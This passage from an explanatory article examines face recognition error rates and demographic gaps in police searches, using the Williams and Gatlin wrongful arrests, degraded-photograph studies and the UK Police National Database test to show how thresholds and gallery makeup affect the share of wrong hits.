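Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises accuracy for each group, then compare the groups' accuracies. Linghu and colleagues criticise this as overly optimistic, because real systems normally use one threshold. In 2019, Grother and colleagues objected similarly to studies that compare missed matches at the same FMR for every group. In the bell curve example, thresholds of 0.4 for the first group and 0.5 for the second would give both an FMR of 0.00003. The results would show no gap in false matches, but a system that used 0.4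 for everyone would still make 43 times as many in the second group as in the first.

Linghu and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of a standard network on RFW, a collection of faces from four racial groups. The larger network's accuracy varied less between groups when each group had its own threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points compared with 0.93 for the smaller network. But its false matches were spread less evenly across groups when they all shared a single threshold, with a Gini coefficient of 0.88 compared with 0.64.

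That rise may come from very few errors. The published Gini coefficients for RFW are all close to multiples of 1/33, as they would be if there were 11 false matches across four groups of equal size. With so few, two or three false matches falling in different groups could account for the whole rise. On a second collection, BFW, the coefficients vary in finer steps, which suggests more false matches, and the larger network again had the higher coefficient, 0.64 compared with 0.44. The objection to separate thresholds doesn't depend on either result, but RFW is too small to rank networks by how much their false matches differ between groups.

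An operator could use a separate threshold for each group, but the system would have to know or estimate each person's group, and it would apply the wrong threshold if the estimate were wrong. NIST suggests setting one threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. This keeps false positives within the limit for every group, but the system misses more matches.

Geradts tried a method that needs no group labels. It compares each photograph with 600 other faces and adjusts the photograph's match scores according to how high those comparisons tend to score. On real photographs degraded to security camera quality, the method reduced the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.8, depending on the system.

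## Face searches with photographs from police investigations

Even the kiosk photographs in NIST's tests show travellers who have stopped in front of a camera. Police often have only a security camera still of someone who was moving, far away or partly covered. The Federation of American Scientists warns that identification under poor conditions may produce many orders of magnitude more errors than verification under tightly controlled ones. A benchmark can help a buyer choose between algorithms, but it doesn't measure their error rates on photographs unlike its own. Two wrongful arrests in the United States show how large the difference between benchmark and police photographs can be.

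### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. King (2023) reconstructed the search for him in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. King, a face recognition researcher, was working for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested for the theft. The still that police used showed the thief at an angle, in shadow and under a baseball cap. King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. In NIST's 2019 verification test, the average distance between the eyes was 113 pixels for mugshots, 69 for visa photographs and 38 for webcam pictures. King knew of no large test on faces as small as the thief's.

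In March 2019 an analyst at the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, with two algorithms. Each returned 243 candidates. An algorithm from about 2018 ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth, and the other, from about 2011, didn't list him. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm returned it. The analyst also tried an FBI system that returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none.

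The analyst chose Williams from the 486 results, although she rated the still "poor" and noted that she could not fully see the hairline, eyebrows, ears or jaw. A supervisor, who received the two photographs but not the lists, approved the choice within four minutes. The report to the Detroit police carried a warning that it was not a positive identification. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to an employee of the shop's security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020. Four days later, the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video.

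### Christopher Gatlin

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a search with an even less suitable image. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, and a camera on a parked bus filmed them. A detective searched a gallery of more than 250,000 local mugshots using a blurry still of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software, whose manual called for high-quality images, returned photos of several people, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the place.

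Officers showed photographs of six men to Feldman, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. After an officer encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. This identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. In February 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges the next month.

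Gatlin has since sued Amazon as well as the police, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). He alleges that Amazon's Rekognition software misidentified him. Amazon says its terms of service prohibit police from using the software for criminal investigations.

### The network's errors and the human ones

As King points out, the software in Williams's case was configured by its operators to list the most similar images it could find, however low their scores. Nobody knew whether the thief was in the gallery, and if he wasn't, any list would have contained only the wrong people. The newer algorithm ranked an innocent man above nearly everyone else in Michigan, which is unsurprising with so few pixels and so many faces. Even with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 49 false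 matches on average.

People then treated the resemblance as evidence of guilt. The search had already picked Williams out of millions because he looked like the man in the still, so a second person's opinion that they looked alike added almost no information. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that placed a person chosen by face recognition among others who looked less like the suspect.

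Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance is a much better check, but police have sometimes ignored it. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else, according to The Washington Post. In New York, where police rules allow a match to be used only as a lead, officers arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him from a line-up. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the attacker she had first described.

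A wrongful arrest can also follow a correct match, so even a perfect network would not prevent all of them. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent cheque after face recognition correctly identified him in a bank's video. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a genuine cheque on the same day. Checking the time of the transaction might have prevented the arrest.

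### How many wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In June, the news site Common Dreams put the number at 15 or more. These counts may use different definitions. The Washington Post's earlier count of eight, for example, included Vernau, whom the software had identified correctly.

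The true number is probably higher, because police seldom disclose that they used face recognition. The Washington Post obtained sufficiently detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One of the 15 departments was in Florence, Kentucky. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let a man arrested there in 2024 sue the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

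These counts don't give an error rate, which would also require knowing how many searches were run, how many led to arrests, and how many of those arrests were correct.

### Why no large labelled collection exists

To measure errors on police images directly, an evaluator would need many such images and the true identity of each person in them. Passport offices and police custody suites know whom they are photographing, but police searching a still from a robbery usually don't know who is in it. Solved cases could supply some names, but they would leave out the people nobody identified, who may be the hardest to recognise. Using a conviction to check a face match would also be circular if the arrest and conviction depended on that match.

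Police images are also hard to sample fairly, because they vary in distance, angle, lighting and what covers the face. The Federation of American Scientists mentions IJB-S, a research collection of surveillance video, as a start but calls for broader tests. In a passage that King quotes, NIST advises owners to measure their algorithm on their own images.

### Making good photographs worse

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by starting with good photographs of known people and degrading them. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal, King and others, August 2025) used this approach to test whether a search can reveal that the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery.

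Bhatta and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge whether the top result of a face search is the right person. Many people have several photographs in a gallery, so the network uses the ranks of the top candidate's other three photographs. If the match is correct, those should also rank near the top. If the candidate is a stranger who happens to have a similar beard or expression in one picture, the others should rank much lower. For example, ranks of 2, 3 and 6 suggest a correct match, while ranks of 40, 300 and 900 suggest a chance resemblance.

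The researchers searched for each person twice, once with four of that person's photographs in the gallery and once with none. They blurred the probes, shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, or simulated air turbulence. One collection also had real photographs of people in sunglasses. The table shows the method's percentage accuracy for white men in that collection. Guessing would give 50%.

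| Face recognition network | Original | Blur | Low resolution | Turbulence | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.8 | 71.9 | 50.0 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| ArcFace | 95.7 | 83.7 | 71.9 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| AdaFace | 96.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| TransFace | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

All four networks do well on good photographs, but FaceNet, the oldest, is no better than guessing at low resolution. A test on mugshots alone would not show most of this difference.

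Bhatta and colleagues also compared their method with a score threshold, using AdaFace and photographs of African-American men from a second collection. With the original photographs, the threshold gave the right answer for 71.4% of searches and their method for 97.7%. But they used a strict threshold, set to allow one false positive in 10,000 searches. A looser one might have done better on this measure, which counts false positives and false negatives equally.

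These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easier than those in a police search. The collection with sunglasses has only about 500 people of each sex, and a search of Michigan's 49 million images is much more likely to find a stranger who looks similar. Bhatta and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each kind of damage and each demographic group. Each test applied one kind of damage, while the still in Williams's case combined low resolution, shadow, an angled view and a hat. King notes that such faults do more harm together than separately.

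The idea behind the method would still have helped Williams. One of his licence photographs ranked ninth and the other was not in the top 243, which King calls an obvious sign that the match was questionable.

### The test of Britain's police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm they use. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a gallery of about 180,000 images, with 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

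Without a threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. However, the probes were custody-style pictures, selfies and other good photographs, not security camera images, and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, ten times as many as in the Williams still.

With a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the false negative identification rate (FNIR) was 8.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 reduced the FNIR to 1.0% and raised the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 2.7%. At 0.70 the FNIR was 0.2% and the FPIR was 32.6%. The table gives the rates for each group in per cent, with the FNIR at the strictest threshold in the last column.

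| Group | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 | FNIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 7.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 | 9.9 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 17.0 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 | 3.1 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 | 1.0 |

The FPIR for Black women is about 99 times that for white women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise, because the standard error of the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself, which may come from one or two false positives. It is much more certain that a gap exists. A threshold of 0.90 removes the false positives for everyone, but the system misses Black people more often than white people, and Asian people least often.

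The results by age differ from NIST's, which showed more false positives for old people than for middle-aged adults. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found an FPIR of 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. This may be because about three quarters of the gallery's photographs show people aged 40 or younger, so older volunteers had fewer people of their own age to resemble.

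Biometric Update reports that the police used version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and that the manufacturer says later versions have much less bias.

### The threshold police chose

Police chiefs learned of the group differences in September 2024 and raised the threshold, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

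The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of correct matches, whereas police lost three quarters of their results. Either many of those results were wrong, or correct matches score much lower with police images than with good photographs, or both.

The authorities have not disclosed the current threshold. The Home Office says that the operational setting finds a person who is in the gallery in more than 99% of searches, which in the laboratory's results corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. That figure also comes from good photographs. Trained users and investigating officers must check every potential match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

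### What share of hits are wrong

An officer who gets a hit, meaning a result above the threshold, needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The FPIR doesn't answer this, because it is a share of searches for people outside the gallery, not a share of hits. Let $q$ be the share of searches for people who are in the gallery. If a search for such a person returns either the right person or nobody, then

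$$\text{share of hits that are wrong} = \frac{(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPIR}}{(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPIR}+q\,(1-\mathrm{FNIR})}$$

In an invented example, police make 10,000 searches, 1,000 of them for people in the gallery. With good photographs, an FPIR of 0.3% gives 27 false hits in the other 9,000 searches, and an FNIR of 5% gives 950 correct hits, so about 3% of all hits are wrong. With poor photographs, an FPIR of 3% and an FNIR of 40% give 270 false hits and 600 correct hits, so about 31% are wrong.

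The result changes greatly with the number of people who are in the gallery, even if both error rates stay the same:

| Searches for people in the gallery | Wrong hits, good photographs | Wrong hits, poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10,000 | 24% | 83% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 3% | 31% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

No benchmark can determine this number for a police force, because it depends on whom the force searches for and whose photographs it holds. A gallery of mugshots leaves out anyone who has never been arrested. Adding driving licence photographs makes the gallery more likely to include the right person, but also adds millions of people who might look like them.

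The same calculation applies to the method for detecting that someone isn't in the gallery. Bhatta and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of searches for people who were in the gallery and people who weren't. If it were right 95% of the time for each group and only one person in ten were in the gallery, then in 10,000 searches it would approve 950 correct matches and 450 false ones, so 32% of its approvals would be wrong.

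The share of wrong hits can also differ between groups. If one in ten of the people searched for is again in the gallery, the National Physical Laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80 imply that about 1% of hits for white women and about 47% of hits for Black women would be wrong.

The mix of people searched for also affects how often false hits occur and who appears among them. The laboratory estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for people outside the gallery would return someone if the six groups were equally common among the probes. If the probes instead matched British arrest figures, in which white men predominate, the share would be 13%. Asian men would then be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the wrong people ranked first.
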